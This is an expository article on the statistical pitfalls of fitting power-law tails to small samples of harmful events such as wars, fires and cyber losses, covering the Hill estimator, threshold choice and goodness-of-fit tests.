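# Statistical pitfalls in claiming power-law tails from small samples of harmful events

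## Power laws, log-normals and other distributions of harm

A power law is a probability distribution in which the chance of an event at least as large as x is proportional to x raised to a fixed negative power. Researchers have fitted power laws to the sizes of cities, earthquakes and wars, and to losses from fires, nuclear accidents and cyber attacks. A power law gives far more weight to very large events than a bell curve does. If a kind of harm follows a power law, a disaster many times worse than any on record is improbable but still worth planning for. Under another distribution that fits the same moderate events, such a disaster may be close to impossible. The choice of distribution therefore matters for assessing the risk of wars, terrorist attacks, data breaches and, more recently, harms from artificial intelligence (AI), but the evidence is usually a short list of large events.

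### From a ranked list to a tail

The severity of a harmful event is its size on a stated scale, such as deaths or dollars. The scale has to be chosen before any statistical analysis, and the choice can change how events rank. Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* ranks 119 wars between 1816 and 1980 by battle deaths per 10,000 people in the combined populations of the countries that fought. The Paraguay–Bolivia war of 1932–1935 comes top, at 382.4, while the First World War scores 141.5 and the Second 106.3. A plain count of deaths would give a very different order.

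Dividing an event's rank by the length of the list gives the share of events at least that severe, which for the Paraguay–Bolivia war is 1 in 119. The list is one sample from the process that generates wars, and the exceedance probability, P(X ≥ x), is the corresponding share for the process itself. The density p(x) describes the same process. The probability that a severity falls between x and x + dx is p(x) dx, and integrating the density from x upwards gives the exceedance probability. To estimate a density, an analyst has to sort events into bins, and at the upper end most bins hold one event or none. Even when Newman drew a million numbers from a known power law, the upper end of the histogram was noisy. He prefers to plot the exceedance probability because it needs no bins.

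The tail is the part of the distribution above a chosen severity, called the threshold or x_min. Analysts fit a tail model only to events above the threshold. Power laws require a threshold because their density grows without limit as x approaches zero, so the formula cannot hold all the way down to zero. For the wars, Newman set the threshold at an intensity of 3.

### The power law

Above its threshold, a power law has the exceedance probability

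P(X ≥ x) = (x / x_min)^(−a)

and the density p(x) = (a / x_min) (x / x_min)^(−(a + 1)). The constant a is the tail index, and a smaller a means a heavier tail. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, illustrates the formula with an invented table of wealth. One person in 250 owns more than 2 million, one in 1,000 more than 4 million, one in 4,000 more than 8 million. Each doubling of wealth divides the number of people by four, wherever on the scale the doubling happens, and since 4 is 2 squared, the tail index is 2. Newman proves that no other distribution has this property of looking the same at every scale. On a plot with logarithmic axes it shows up as a straight line with slope −a.

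The estimated probability of an extreme event depends heavily on the tail index, a. Under a power law, the probability that an event above the threshold is at least 1,000 times the threshold is 1,000^(−a). This is 1 in 1,000 when a = 1, about 1 in 32,000 when a = 1.5, and 1 in a million when a = 2. If the threshold is 10 deaths, this is the probability that an attack that kills at least 10 people kills at least 10,000. An error of 0.5 in the index changes the probability by a factor of about 32, and estimates of the index from a few large events are unstable.

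### Its rivals

The normal distribution can be ruled out early for most kinds of harm. In *Understanding the Improbable*, a survey of environmental economics, Conte and Kelly (2021) report that the best normal fit to damage from US hurricanes put only 1 percent of storms above $31.1 billion, yet three of the last 71 storms had exceeded that amount. More serious alternatives to the pure power law are the log-normal, the stretched exponential, the exponential and the power law with a cut-off, all of which Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) tabulate alongside it in *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data*.

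A quantity is log-normal if its logarithm follows a normal distribution, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Its density is proportional to

(1/x) exp(−(ln x − μ)² / (2σ²))

and its exceedance probability above the threshold is Q((ln x − μ)/σ) / Q((ln x_min − μ)/σ), where Q(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds z. Each doubling of severity cuts the exceedance probability by a larger factor than the doubling before it. On logarithmic axes the line bends steadily downwards, though over a short range the bend can be so slight that power laws and log-normals are hard to tell apart.

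The exponential has P(X ≥ x) = exp(−λ(x − x_min)), with λ a constant rate. Every added unit of severity cuts the chance by the same factor, as every added hour does for a decaying radioactive sample. The stretched exponential replaces x by a power of x:

P(X ≥ x) = exp(−λ(x^β − x_min^β)), with β between 0 and 1

With β = 1/2, quadrupling the severity does roughly what doubling does under an exponential.

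A power law with cut-off multiplies the power-law density by an exponential, so that p(x) is proportional to x^(−(a + 1)) exp(−λx). Its exceedance probability is Γ(−a, λx) / Γ(−a, λx_min), where Γ is the incomplete gamma function. The tail follows the power law until severity nears 1/λ, then falls much faster. Newman suggests this form for the areas of wildfires on US federal land, which span six orders of magnitude.

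The table below compares the models numerically. The parameters of the first four are chosen so that one tail event in ten exceeds ten times the threshold. The last is a power law with a = 1 and a cut-off scale, 1/λ, of 100 times the threshold.

| Model | Chance of exceeding 10 × x_min | 100 × x_min | 1,000 × x_min |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, a = 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Log-normal, μ = ln x_min, σ = 1.4 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1.2 million |
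| Stretched exponential, β = 1/2 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 14,500 | 1 in 145 trillion |
| Exponential | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 billion | 1 in 10^111 |
| Power law with cut-off | 1 in 13 | 1 in 640 | 1 in 250 million |

A sample of 50 tail events, the largest about 30 times the threshold, provides data only near the first column, but the question about catastrophe concerns the last column.

### Heavy, fat and thin

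Writers use "heavy-tailed", "fat-tailed" and "power law" interchangeably, although the terms have different meanings. Nair, Wierman and Zwart remark in their textbook *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails* that five people from different fields are likely to define "heavy-tailed" in five ways. Their own definition is based on a comparison with the exponential. A distribution is heavy-tailed if, for every rate μ > 0, the ratio of its exceedance probability to exp(−μx) is unbounded as x grows. Power laws, log-normals and stretched exponentials with β below 1 all meet this definition. The exponential does not, and neither does a power law with an exponential cut-off, because its tail eventually falls too steeply.

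"Fat-tailed" is a narrower term, which Conte and Kelly apply to distributions that behave like a power law for large x. They reserve "heavy-tailed" for distributions whose tails fall more slowly than an exponential but faster than any power law. Their definition of "heavy-tailed" therefore excludes power laws, which Nair and colleagues include. Taleb avoids the term "heavy tails". He calls any distribution with more extreme values than the normal distribution "thick-tailed", and uses "fat tails" for both power laws and other extremely thick tails because, he argues, data cannot separate the two.

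From here on, heavy-tailed has the broad meaning used by Nair and colleagues, fat-tailed means having a power-law tail, and thin-tailed means having a tail that falls faster than every power law. Under these definitions, a log-normal is both heavy-tailed and thin-tailed, but it can still produce alarming events. Taleb points out that a log-normal behaves like a thin-tailed distribution when its variance is low and like a very thick-tailed one when its variance is high, and he warns against treating log-normal data as good news.

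Whether a tail is called fat or thin also depends on what one measures. Conte and Kelly note that Hurricane Patricia, the most intense on record by central air pressure, beat the previous record by about 1 percent, and they judge hurricane intensity to be thin-tailed. For damage, Katrina was 10 percent above the second most damaging storm since 1980, which was itself 44 percent above the third, and formal estimates give damage a fat tail. Two or three records are weak evidence by themselves, but the reasoning behind the comparison is sound. Under a power law with a above 1, events that exceed a level u average u × a/(a − 1), so at a = 2 they average twice u. Under an exponential they average u + 1/λ, so the average excess stays the same as u rises.

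### One exponent, several notations

The density has exponent a + 1, where a is the exponent of the exceedance probability. Many papers, including those of Newman and of Clauset and colleagues, report the density exponent as α. Taleb uses α for the tail index a, as do Chen and Wang (2024) in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima and rare large values, instead uses a shape parameter ξ = 1/a, which grows as the tail gets heavier. *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* (Belzile and Davison, 2026) uses ξ throughout.

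Newman's estimate for the wars shows how much damage a mix-up can do. He reports 1.80, with a standard error of 0.09.

| Works | Symbol | Relation to the tail index a | Value for Newman's wars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newman; Clauset and colleagues | α | a + 1 | 1.80 |
| Chen and Wang; Taleb | α | a | 0.80 |
| Conte and Kelly | k | a | 0.80 |
| Belzile and Davison | ξ | 1/a | 1.25 |

A reader who mistook Newman's 1.80 for a tail index would put the chance of a thousandfold exceedance at about 1 in 250,000, when it is 1 in 250 under his fit. Some authors also call ξ the tail index, so a "tail index of 0.5" can mean either a = 2 or a = 0.5, depending on the paper.

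### When the mean and the variance are infinite

A power-law tail has an infinite mean when its exponent a is 1 or less. If the events are sorted into severity bands, each reaching twice as high as the one below, then at a = 1 each band holds half as many events as the one below it, but those events are twice as severe. Each band therefore adds the same amount to the mean, and because the bands never end, the sum is infinite. If a is below 1, each band adds even more than the one below. The contributions shrink once a is above 1, and the mean is then finite. It equals x_min × a/(a − 1), which rises steeply as a approaches 1, from twice the threshold x_min at a = 2 to eleven times at a = 1.1. The variance depends on squared severities, which quadruple from band to band, so it is infinite when a is 2 or less. Chen and Wang give the general rule that the average of the nth power of severity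 is infinite whenever a is n or less.

Any actual list of events has a finite average, but that average does not settle. The largest of n events typically lies near x_min × n^(1/a), the level that one event in n exceeds. For a = 0.8, that is about 320 times the threshold in a list of 100 events and about 5,600 times in a list of 1,000. The largest event alone then adds roughly 3 times the threshold to the average of the shorter list and nearly 6 times to that of the longer, so the average keeps rising as the list grows. Newman concludes that an average from such data is not a reliable guide to what another sample of the same kind would show.

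The sample average also tends to be too low. *Sampling from naturally truncated power laws* (2009) analyses samples from a large but finite population, which therefore has a true mean. When the index is below 1, the sample average is typically well below the population average, because most samples miss the few very large values that make up most of the total. Above 1, the paper finds no systematic shift. Taleb is more pessimistic about indices slightly above 1, and the arithmetic supports him. Under the power law behind the "80/20 rule", with an index a little over 1.1, about 92 percent of observations lie below the true mean. The errors cancel when averaged over many samples, but a typical small sample still gives an average that is too low.

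When a is 2 or below, the variance is infinite. The usual margin of error for an average, the standard deviation divided by the square root of the sample size, then fails because there is no finite standard deviation for the sample to estimate. If a is above 1, the average still converges, but very slowly. Taleb calculates how many observations are needed to match the precision of 30 observations from a normal distribution. For one-sided stable distributions, a family with power-law tails, the answer is 737 at an index of 1.5 and about 1.9 million at 1.25.

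One objection to infinite-mean models is that the money and lives that can be lost are finite, so the mean harm must be finite too. Chen and Wang accept that losses are finite but reply that infinite-mean models often fit them better, and that capping the model or lightening its tail can give misleading results. Conte and Kelly interpret an estimated infinite moment more practically, as a sign that the data contain few or no events near the upper bound. On that view, a tail index below 1 is mainly a warning against trusting the average of the recorded events, and it does not show how large the worst possible event is.

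Published indices below 1 are common. Chen and Wang collect estimates of 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses and for nuclear power accidents, about 0.85 for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta, and 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquake losses. They chose the examples to show that infinite-mean models occur, so the list can't be used to estimate how often harms in general have an infinite mean. Some of the estimates are also uncertain. Six of eight lines of banking business had an estimated index below 1 for losses from operational failures, but the difference from 1 was statistically significant for only two.

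### The generalized Pareto limit

Extreme value theory offers a way to model a tail without first choosing among the distributions above. For a very wide class of distributions, as the threshold u rises, the chance that an event above u exceeds it by more than x approaches

(1 + ξx/s)^(−1/ξ)

where s is a scale that depends on the threshold. The formula defines the generalized Pareto distribution, and the result bears the names of Pickands, Balkema and de Haan. A positive ξ gives a power-law tail with a = 1/ξ, and an infinite mean once ξ reaches 1. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes the exponential exp(−x/s). A negative ξ gives a tail that stops dead at a finite maximum, s/|ξ| above the threshold. An analyst can thus fit one formula and let the estimate of ξ indicate which kind of tail the data favour.

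However, the theorem describes a limit, and in practice the threshold is finite, with a finite number of events above it. Belzile and Davison stress that the models come from asymptotic theory but are fitted to finite data, so any extrapolation is only as trustworthy as the fit. Convergence to the limit can be extremely slow. For normally distributed data, the limiting ξ is 0, but the fitted value is negative at any practical threshold, which would imply that the data have a hard maximum.

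Log-normal data produce the opposite error, which is worse for the study of catastrophes. Their limiting ξ is also 0, but the ξ that fits best at a finite threshold can be well above 0. Belzile and Davison describe a correction that replaces the limit with the value of ξ suited to the threshold in use. For a log-normal with σ = 1.4, that value is about 0.40 at a threshold that one event in 100 exceeds, which corresponds to a power law with a tail index of 2.5. At a threshold that one event in 10,000 exceeds, ξ falls only to 0.29, an index of about 3.4. A positive estimate of ξ is therefore weak evidence of a fat tail unless the threshold is very high, and a very high threshold leaves few events to fit. Belzile and Davison suggest that the fit needs at least 20 or so events above the threshold, whatever the size of the full record.

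## Estimating the tail index from a few large events

Once an analyst has assumed a power law and set a threshold, only the tail index a remains to be estimated. The usual method is maximum likelihood, which chooses the value of a that makes the recorded severities most probable. The textbook margin of error depends only on the estimate and the number of tail events. The true uncertainty is usually larger, because the threshold is also estimated from the data and because a single disaster can change the estimate of a substantially.

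### The maximum-likelihood estimate

Suppose n independent events lie above the threshold, with severities x_1 to x_n. The probability density of the whole list is the product of the individual densities, and the logarithm of that product is

ln L(a) = n ln a − n ln x_min − (a + 1) Σ ln(x_i / x_min)

At the maximum the derivative with respect to a is zero, so n/a = Σ ln(x_i / x_min). The estimate is therefore

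a = n / Σ ln(x_i / x_min)

Statisticians call this the Hill estimator, after Hill's 1975 paper, though Clauset and colleagues trace the formula to Muniruzzaman in 1957. If severity follows a power law, the logarithm of x/x_min follows an exponential distribution with rate a and mean 1/a. The analyst therefore averages these logarithms and takes the reciprocal to estimate a. Specialists in extreme value theory often stop at the average, which estimates ξ = 1/a directly.

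The standard error comes from the curvature of ln L at its peak. The second derivative there is −n/a², so the standard error is about a/√n. With 100 tail events the standard error is 10 percent of the index, and with 25 it is 20 percent. Events below the threshold do not count toward n, so a record of 10,000 incidents with 25 in the tail has n = 25.

For small samples, a/√n slightly understates the standard deviation of the estimate. When the threshold is fixed in advance, the exact standard deviation is a × n / ((n − 1)√(n − 2)), which follows from results in Clauset and colleagues. The average estimate is a × n/(n − 1). With ten events, the estimate is 11 percent too high on average, and its standard deviation is 39 percent of the true index, compared with the 32 percent given by a/√n. A higher index means a thinner tail, so this bias is in the direction that understates the risk of catastrophe.

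Death counts need one more adjustment because they are whole numbers, while the formula assumes a continuous scale. Clauset and colleagues replace x_min with x_min − ½ inside the logarithm, which makes the estimated density exponent accurate to about 1 percent when the threshold is at least 6. Without the adjustment, the threshold has to be about 100 for the same accuracy.

### Straight lines on logarithmic axes

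An older method is to plot the data on logarithmic axes, fit a straight line by least squares and read the index from the slope. Pareto used it on wealth in the late nineteenth century, and it is still common. To test it, Clauset and colleagues generated 10,000 severities from a power law with a = 1.5 and a threshold of 1, once as continuous values and once as whole numbers, and tried to recover the index by six methods. The table gives their results, converted from the density exponent to the tail index.

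| Method | Whole-number data | Continuous data |
|---|---|---|
| Line through a histogram, equal bins | 0.5 ± 0.1 | 0.39 ± 0.05 |
| Line through a histogram, bins widening with severity | 0.5 ± 0.1 | 0.19 ± 0.02 |
| Line through the cumulated histogram | 1.37 ± 0.02 | 1.480 ± 0.004 |
| Line through the ranked list | 1.570 ± 0.006 | 1.4869 ± 0.0003 |
| Maximum likelihood, continuous formula | 3.46 ± 0.03 | 1.50 ± 0.02 |
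| Maximum likelihood, whole-number formula | 1.49 ± 0.02 | 1.19 ± 0.01 |

Fitting lines to log-log histograms gave the worst estimates. The true distribution has a finite mean of three times the threshold, but every histogram estimate implies an infinite mean. The sparse bins at the upper end explain part of the error. Zero has no logarithm, so empty bins drop out of the fit, and the occupied bins around them flatten the line.

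Lines fitted to the ranked list gave much closer estimates, but their margins of error are useless. The estimate of 1.4869 is more than 40 of its own standard errors from the true value. Least squares assumes that the points scatter independently around the line, with normally distributed errors. In a ranked list, each point counts all the events above it, so neighbouring points have correlated errors and the fit looks far more precise than it is.

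A high r², the share of variance that the line explains, does not make the method reliable. Log-normal data can also look almost straight, and even a poor fit can explain most of the variance. The line also need not equal 1 at the threshold, where the exceedance probability is 1 by definition, so it may not describe a probability distribution. Maximum likelihood avoids these problems if the formula matches the type of data, but the wrong formula can give a badly wrong estimate, as the 3.46 in the table shows. Maximum likelihood also does not test whether the data follow a power law, so that requires separate tests.

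### Ten events and twenty events

A small example shows how much one event can matter. Take ten severities above a threshold of 1:

1.1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6, 2, 2.5, 3.3, 5, 10 and 300

The natural logarithms of the ten event sizes, each divided by the threshold, add up to 13.50, so the estimated tail index is a = 10/13.50 ≈ 0.74, and the fitted distribution has an infinite mean. Without the largest event, the logarithms add up to 7.80, so a = 9/7.80 ≈ 1.15, and the fitted mean is finite, at about 7.5 times the threshold. The estimated chance that a tail event is more than 1,000 times the threshold falls from 1 in 170 to 1 in 2,900. The largest event should not be deleted from the record, but a record that ended a year earlier might not have included it.

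The other nine events lie almost exactly at the levels that divide a power law with a = 1 into ten equally likely parts. The Hill estimator dampens the effect of the largest event because it uses log severities. That event makes up 91 percent of the total severity but only 42 percent of the total log severity. A least-squares line through the ranked list is more sensitive to the largest event, giving an index of 0.41 with it and 0.99 without it.

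If the threshold is known and the power law holds, the log severities are exponential, and 2a times their sum follows a chi-squared distribution with 2n degrees of freedom. This gives an exact confidence interval for a. The 95 percent interval is 0.36 to 1.27 for the ten events and 0.53 to 2.02 for the nine. The two point estimates fall on opposite sides of 1, but both intervals include 1, so we cannot tell from either version of the record whether the mean is finite.

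Suppose 20 tail events give an estimated index of exactly 1. The 95 percent interval for the index is about 0.61 to 1.48. At the lower end, one tail event in 68 is more than 1,000 times the threshold, and at the upper end one in 28,000 is. The two probabilities differ by a factor of about 400. The next table repeats the calculation for other sample sizes, always with an estimate of 1.

| Tail events | 95% interval for a | Chance of exceeding 1,000 × x_min | Ratio of the two chances |
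|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.48 to 1.71 | 1 in 27 to 1 in 130,000 | about 4,900 |
| 20 | 0.61 to 1.48 | 1 in 68 to 1 in 28,000 | about 400 |
| 50 | 0.74 to 1.30 | 1 in 170 to 1 in 7,700 | about 46 |
| 100 | 0.81 to 1.21 | 1 in 280 to 1 in 4,100 | about 15 |
| 1,000 | 0.94 to 1.06 | 1 in 660 to 1 in 1,500 | about 2.4 |

Because the index is an exponent, the ratios grow with the size of the event. At a million times the threshold, the ratio for 20 events is squared, reaching about 170,000. An estimate such as "a = 1.0 ± 0.2" is therefore close to uninformative as a forecast of catastrophe, even though it sounds fairly precise.

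### Where the tail begins

All these intervals assume a known threshold, but analysts almost never know it. Lederer, Sabourin and Taheri (2025), in *Adaptive tail index estimation*, call choosing it "notoriously difficult". A low threshold biases the estimate by including moderate events that do not follow the power law. Raising the threshold removes that bias but leaves few events, which makes the estimate erratic.

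Log-normal data, which can pass for a power law at any finite threshold, show how large the bias can be. With σ = 1.4, as in the previous section, an analyst with unlimited data and a threshold at the median would get a Hill estimate of about 0.9, which implies an infinite mean even though the true mean is finite. The estimate would be 1.5 at a threshold that one event in ten exceeds, and 2.6 at one that one event in 1,000 exceeds. Each estimate, taken alone, would look precise because its standard error would be small.

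Clauset and colleagues measured how the choice of threshold biases the estimate when a power law holds only above a certain severity. They used a test distribution that followed a power law with a = 1.5 above a severity of 100 and an exponential below it, joined smoothly. They drew 5,000 samples of 2,500 events each and fitted every sample with a range of thresholds. On average, the estimate was accurate with the threshold at 100. The error grew quickly as the threshold dropped below 100 and slowly as it rose above 100. A threshold that is somewhat too high is therefore safer than one that is too low, as long as enough events remain.

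The traditional tool is the Hill plot, which shows the estimate for every possible number of tail events. The analyst looks for a level stretch of the curve and reads off the index there. In the ten-event example, the estimate is 0.74 with a threshold of 1. Raising the threshold to 2 leaves five events and an estimate of 0.61, and raising it to 5 leaves two events and an estimate of 0.42. There is no level stretch, and the estimate declines because the single event of 300 gains weight as the others drop out.

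Hill plots of larger samples can be just as hard to read, and the textbook writer Resnick calls such plots "Hill horror plots". Belzile and Davison compare the curve of a Hill plot to the path of a particle in Brownian motion. Estimates at neighbouring thresholds share most of their events, so they drift together and can produce level stretches by chance. If the tail approaches a power law slowly, the plot also has a trend. *Bias-corrected empirical likelihood-based inference for the tail index under heavy-tailed models* (Liang and Nolde, 2026) shows a Hill plot for 500 draws from a Student t distribution with a true index of 5. It is difficult to pick a range in which the estimate is stable without already knowing the true index.

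Clauset and colleagues choose the threshold by a fixed rule instead of by eye. For each candidate threshold, they fit a power law to the events above it and measure the largest vertical gap between the fitted and observed cumulative distributions (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance). They keep the threshold with the smallest gap. The gap is large when the threshold is too low, because a power law doesn't describe the smaller events, and also when it is too high, because so few events remain that chance scatter dominates.

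They also suggest, as rules of thumb, that about 50 tail events are enough to estimate the exponent reliably when the threshold is known, and that about 1,000 are needed to locate the threshold. They report an accuracy of about 1 percent for 50 events, but this is the average error of the density exponent over many samples. In any one sample of 50, the standard error of a is still 14 percent of its value. The second rule comes from the test distribution with the smooth join, which they designed to be difficult. Locating a sharper break would take fewer events.

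Few records of harm contain 1,000 tail events. Of the 24 data sets that Clauset and colleagues analyse, only eight have at least 1,000 events above the estimated threshold, and the only disaster record among them is a catalogue of 19,302 Californian earthquakes. The data set for terrorist attacks has 547 tail events, the one for forest fires has 521, the one for wars has 70 and the one for electrical blackouts has 59.

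Even these counts are uncertain. An analyst can measure the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which involves drawing a new record of the same length at random from the original, with repeats allowed, re-estimating the threshold and the index, and repeating this about 1,000 times. The spread of the results indicates how much the estimates might have differed with another record of the same kind. For forest fires, the count of tail events is 521 ± 6,801, out of 203,785 fires on record. Because the uncertainty is 13 times the estimate, the best threshold in some resamples must have been low enough to admit many thousands of extra fires, so the procedure had not really located the start of the tail.

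Allowing for uncertainty in the threshold more than doubles the error on the tail index for wars. Using 115 wars between 1816 and 1980, Clauset and colleagues estimate the threshold at 2.1 ± 3.5 battle deaths per 10,000 people, which leaves 70 ± 14 wars in the tail, and the tail index at 0.7 ± 0.2. The textbook formula would give an error of only 0.7/√70, or 0.08. Newman's estimate of 0.80 ± 0.09 for nearly the same wars looks more precise largely because he treated a threshold of 3 as known.

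The larger error changes the conclusion about the mean. With an error of 0.08, the index is more than three standard errors below 1 and an infinite mean seems well established, but with an error of 0.2 it is only one and a half standard errors below 1, and a finite mean remains quite possible. The larger error also widens forecasts. A war 100 times as intense as the threshold would kill about 2 percent of the combined population in battle. With a = 0.7, one tail war in 25 is at least that intense, but changing a by one standard error of 0.2 in either direction makes it one in 10 or one in 63.

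More data do not necessarily solve the problem. For the earthquakes, the textbook formula a/√n gives an error of 0.006 with 11,697 tail events, but the published error is 0.04, about seven times as large. An error bar that equals a/√n therefore suggests that the analyst treated the threshold as known, and it is best read as a lower limit on the uncertainty.

### More than forty ways to choose a threshold

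Belzile and Davison review more than 40 alternatives to the Hill plot and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov rule and find none entirely satisfactory. Some of the simplest are wrong in principle. For example, using a fixed share of the data, such as the top 10 percent, leaves a bias that never disappears, because the share should shrink as the record grows.

In the first of two large simulations, Belzile and Davison compared 18 procedures that fit a generalized Pareto distribution to samples of 2,000 observations from 16 known distributions. Each procedure estimated the level that one observation in 1,000 exceeds. The benchmark was an oracle that uses the true answer to pick the best available threshold. The procedures' typical error was 1.6 to 2.0 times the oracle's for exponential data and 2.9 to 4.8 times for a distribution with a tail index of 1. No procedure was best in every case, and many returned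 the lowest threshold available.

The second simulation covered 21 procedures, most of them built on the Hill estimator, and again none was clearly best. One failed to return a usable threshold in about 80 percent of cases. Some had low errors on average but could "fail catastrophically for particular datasets". Several were also sensitive to moderate events that should be irrelevant. When the search covered the whole sample instead of only its upper half, they often gave much lower thresholds and heavier estimated tails.

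Belzile and Davison consider a tail index near 1 unrealistic outside certain applications in finance and networks, and they expect most environmental data to have an index of 4 or more. If the indices of 0.6 to 0.7 that Chen and Wang collected for cyber losses and nuclear accidents are roughly right, some of the most concerning harms fall in the range where the threshold procedures did worst. Data sets for these harms also contain far fewer than 2,000 events.

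Daily rainfall in Padova shows how much estimates from real data can depend on the procedure. The record covers the summers of 1878 to 2016 and contains 3,311 days with more than 2 mm of rain. Belzile and Davison used it to estimate the 100-year level, meaning the daily total that the wettest day of a summer exceeds once a century on average. Across the 21 mostly Hill-based procedures, the number of days in the tail ranged from 1 to 665, and the estimated 100-year level ranged from 48 to 348 mm.

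The record shows that both extremes are wrong. It is longer than a century, so the 100-year level should lie near its largest values, but 45 days exceeded 48 mm and only one exceeded 118 mm. Generalized Pareto fits to the same data, using between 34 and 663 days, gave 100-year levels between 108 and 125 mm. Their extra scale parameter absorbs much of the misfit near the threshold. The Hill estimator lacks this parameter and can only fit a power-law tail, which may describe rainfall poorly. Most records of harm allow no comparable check, because the question concerns events far beyond any recorded.

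Insurance losses from Danish fires, a standard test case, give equally scattered thresholds. Of the 2,167 losses, the Hill-based procedures keep from 17 to 1,796. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov rule keeps 1,564, or 72 percent, which is a large share for a tail. This is odd because a theoretical analysis that Belzile and Davison cite finds that the rule tends to set thresholds too high, which would keep too few losses. They suspect that searching for a threshold may be misguided, because in most data the change from ordinary to extreme behaviour is gradual and no correct threshold exists.

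Two recent papers try to limit the error from a poorly chosen threshold instead of looking for the ideal one. Lederer and colleagues split the error of the Hill estimate into a sampling part, which has a known formula and shrinks as the number of tail events grows, and a bias part, which is unknown and increases with that number. The best compromise is the largest number of tail events for which the bias is no bigger than the sampling error. At that point the total error is at most twice the sampling part, with a probability that the analyst sets in advance. Their rule uses the data to pick a number that performs nearly as well, without estimating the bias. The guarantee holds for finite samples, but it assumes that the distribution has a power-law tail and that the record is long enough for the bias to be small at some threshold. The required length is unknown without stronger assumptions.

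Liang and Nolde correct the bias directly. They point out that bias also shifts the usual 95 percent confidence interval, which then contains the true value less than 95 percent of the time. Their correction models how the log severities depart from a pure power law as the threshold falls. The rate of this departure is nearly impossible to estimate, so they fix it at a conventional value. In simulations with samples of 500, the correction gave lower overall error than the plain Hill estimator when the data approached a power law slowly as the threshold rose. But in the slowest case they tried, the intervals based on the conventional value still contained the true value less than 95 percent of the time.

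At the conventional value, correcting for bias gives an estimate with four times the variance of the Hill estimator. A corrected estimate from 80 tail events therefore has the same sampling error as an uncorrected one from 20. If a record has only 20 tail events, the estimate is already imprecise, and the correction removes most of the precision it has.

### Estimators that lean towards a heavier tail

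In designing a dike or setting an insurance reserve, overestimating the tail index is worse than underestimating it, but the methods so far treat the two errors as equally bad. *Large and Moderate Deviations for Conservative Tail-Index Estimation* (Gösgens, van Parys and Zwart, 2026) starts from this asymmetry. If the estimate is (1 + θ) times the true index a, the forecast probability of an event x times the threshold is too low by a factor of x^(θa). With a true index of 1 and an estimate of 1.2, the forecast is too low by a factor of four for an event 1,000 times the threshold, and by a factor of 16 for one a million times the threshold. An estimate that is too low leads to a dike that is higher than necessary, which wastes money but still prevents flooding.

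One way to avoid overestimating the tail index a is to multiply the Hill estimate by 1 − θ, where θ is a safety margin between 0 and 1. As the number k of tail events grows, the probability that the reduced estimate still exceeds a falls roughly as exp(−k f(θ)), with f(θ) = −θ − ln(1 − θ). This probability falls faster when θ is larger. But the reduced estimate remains biased even with unlimited data, because it converges to (1 − θ)a rather than a.

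Gösgens and colleagues prove that this trade-off cannot be improved within the broad class of estimators that use the same k largest events and give the same answer whatever the unit of measurement. No other estimator in this class can match the speed of that fall with a smaller bias. The restriction on units is mild, because an estimate that changed when deaths were counted in thousands would be hard to defend.

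For 20 events from an exact power law with a known threshold, the chi-squared distribution implies that the ordinary Hill estimate of the tail index is too high in 53 percent of samples. Reducing this to 5 percent requires cutting the estimate by about a third. An estimate of 1 becomes 0.66, and the forecast probability that an event exceeds the threshold 1,000-fold rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 97. With 200 events, a cut of 11 percent is enough, and the forecast probability is about 1 in 460. The reduced estimate suits an engineer who needs a safety margin, but it would be misleading as evidence that a type of harm has a very heavy tail, because the cut itself makes the tail look heavier.

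The guarantee holds for each power-law-tailed distribution separately as the record grows, but not for all of them at once at any given sample size. Gösgens and colleagues show this by taking any distribution, leaving it unchanged up to a severity that a record of n events will almost certainly not reach, and attaching a power law with any index beyond that point. The record looks the same whichever index they attach, so it contains no information about the true tail. Only estimators that shrink towards zero whatever the data would be safe in every such case, and these are useless. Any estimate of a therefore assumes both that the power law already holds among the recorded events and that it continues beyond the largest of them, and statistical tests can check only the first of these.

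## Tests that compare a power law with its rivals, and the samples they need

The Hill estimator gives a tail index for any list of severities, even one drawn from an exponential distribution. Clauset and colleagues therefore add two tests. The goodness-of-fit test checks whether the events deviate from the fitted power law more than chance would explain, and the likelihood ratio test compares the power law with a named rival, such as a log-normal. Most records of harm contain only a few dozen large events, so a power law usually passes the goodness-of-fit test whether or not it is true, and the comparison with a log-normal is often inconclusive.

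### Measuring the misfit

The goodness-of-fit test uses simulated records that follow a power law by design. They show how much misfit chance alone produces. The analyst works through five steps:

1. Fit a threshold and a tail index to the real record.
2. Measure the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, or largest gap, between the tail events and the fitted power law.
3. Simulate a record of the same length. If 10 percent of the real events lie in the tail, each simulated event has a 10 percent chance of coming from the fitted power law. Otherwise it is a copy of a real event below the threshold, picked at random.
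4. Fit a new threshold and a new index to the simulated record, and measure its distance from its own fitted power law.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times. The p-value is the share of simulated records that stray further than the real one.

Clauset and colleagues reject the power law if p is 0.1 or less, a rule that also rejects it for about one in ten samples that do come from a power law. They recommend at least 1/(4ε²) simulations to estimate p to within ε, which is 2,500 simulations for an accuracy of 0.01.

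Refitting each simulated record matters because a curve fitted to a sample lies closer to it than the true curve does. With 100 tail events and a known threshold, one power-law sample in ten has a gap above 0.12 from the true curve, while the same share has a gap above only 0.098 from its own fitted curve. Standard Kolmogorov–Smirnov tables assume a curve fixed in advance, so using them after fitting rejects the power law too rarely. Goldstein, Morris and Yen (2004), in *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution*, found this error in two earlier applications of the test. They simulated 10,000 power laws at each of 14 sample sizes to calculate corrected limits for whole-number data that start at 1. Their limit for 100 observations is 0.058.

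A power law fitted to the ten severities from the previous section (nine from 1.1 to 10, and one of 300) passes easily. Its largest gap from the data is 0.11, and the limit for ten events is about 0.30. An exponential fitted to the same events has a gap of 0.65 and fails, because it cannot fit both the event of 300 and the nine smaller ones. Without the event of 300, the exponential's gap shrinks to 0.20 and it passes too, so this record can rule out even an exponential only because of one event.

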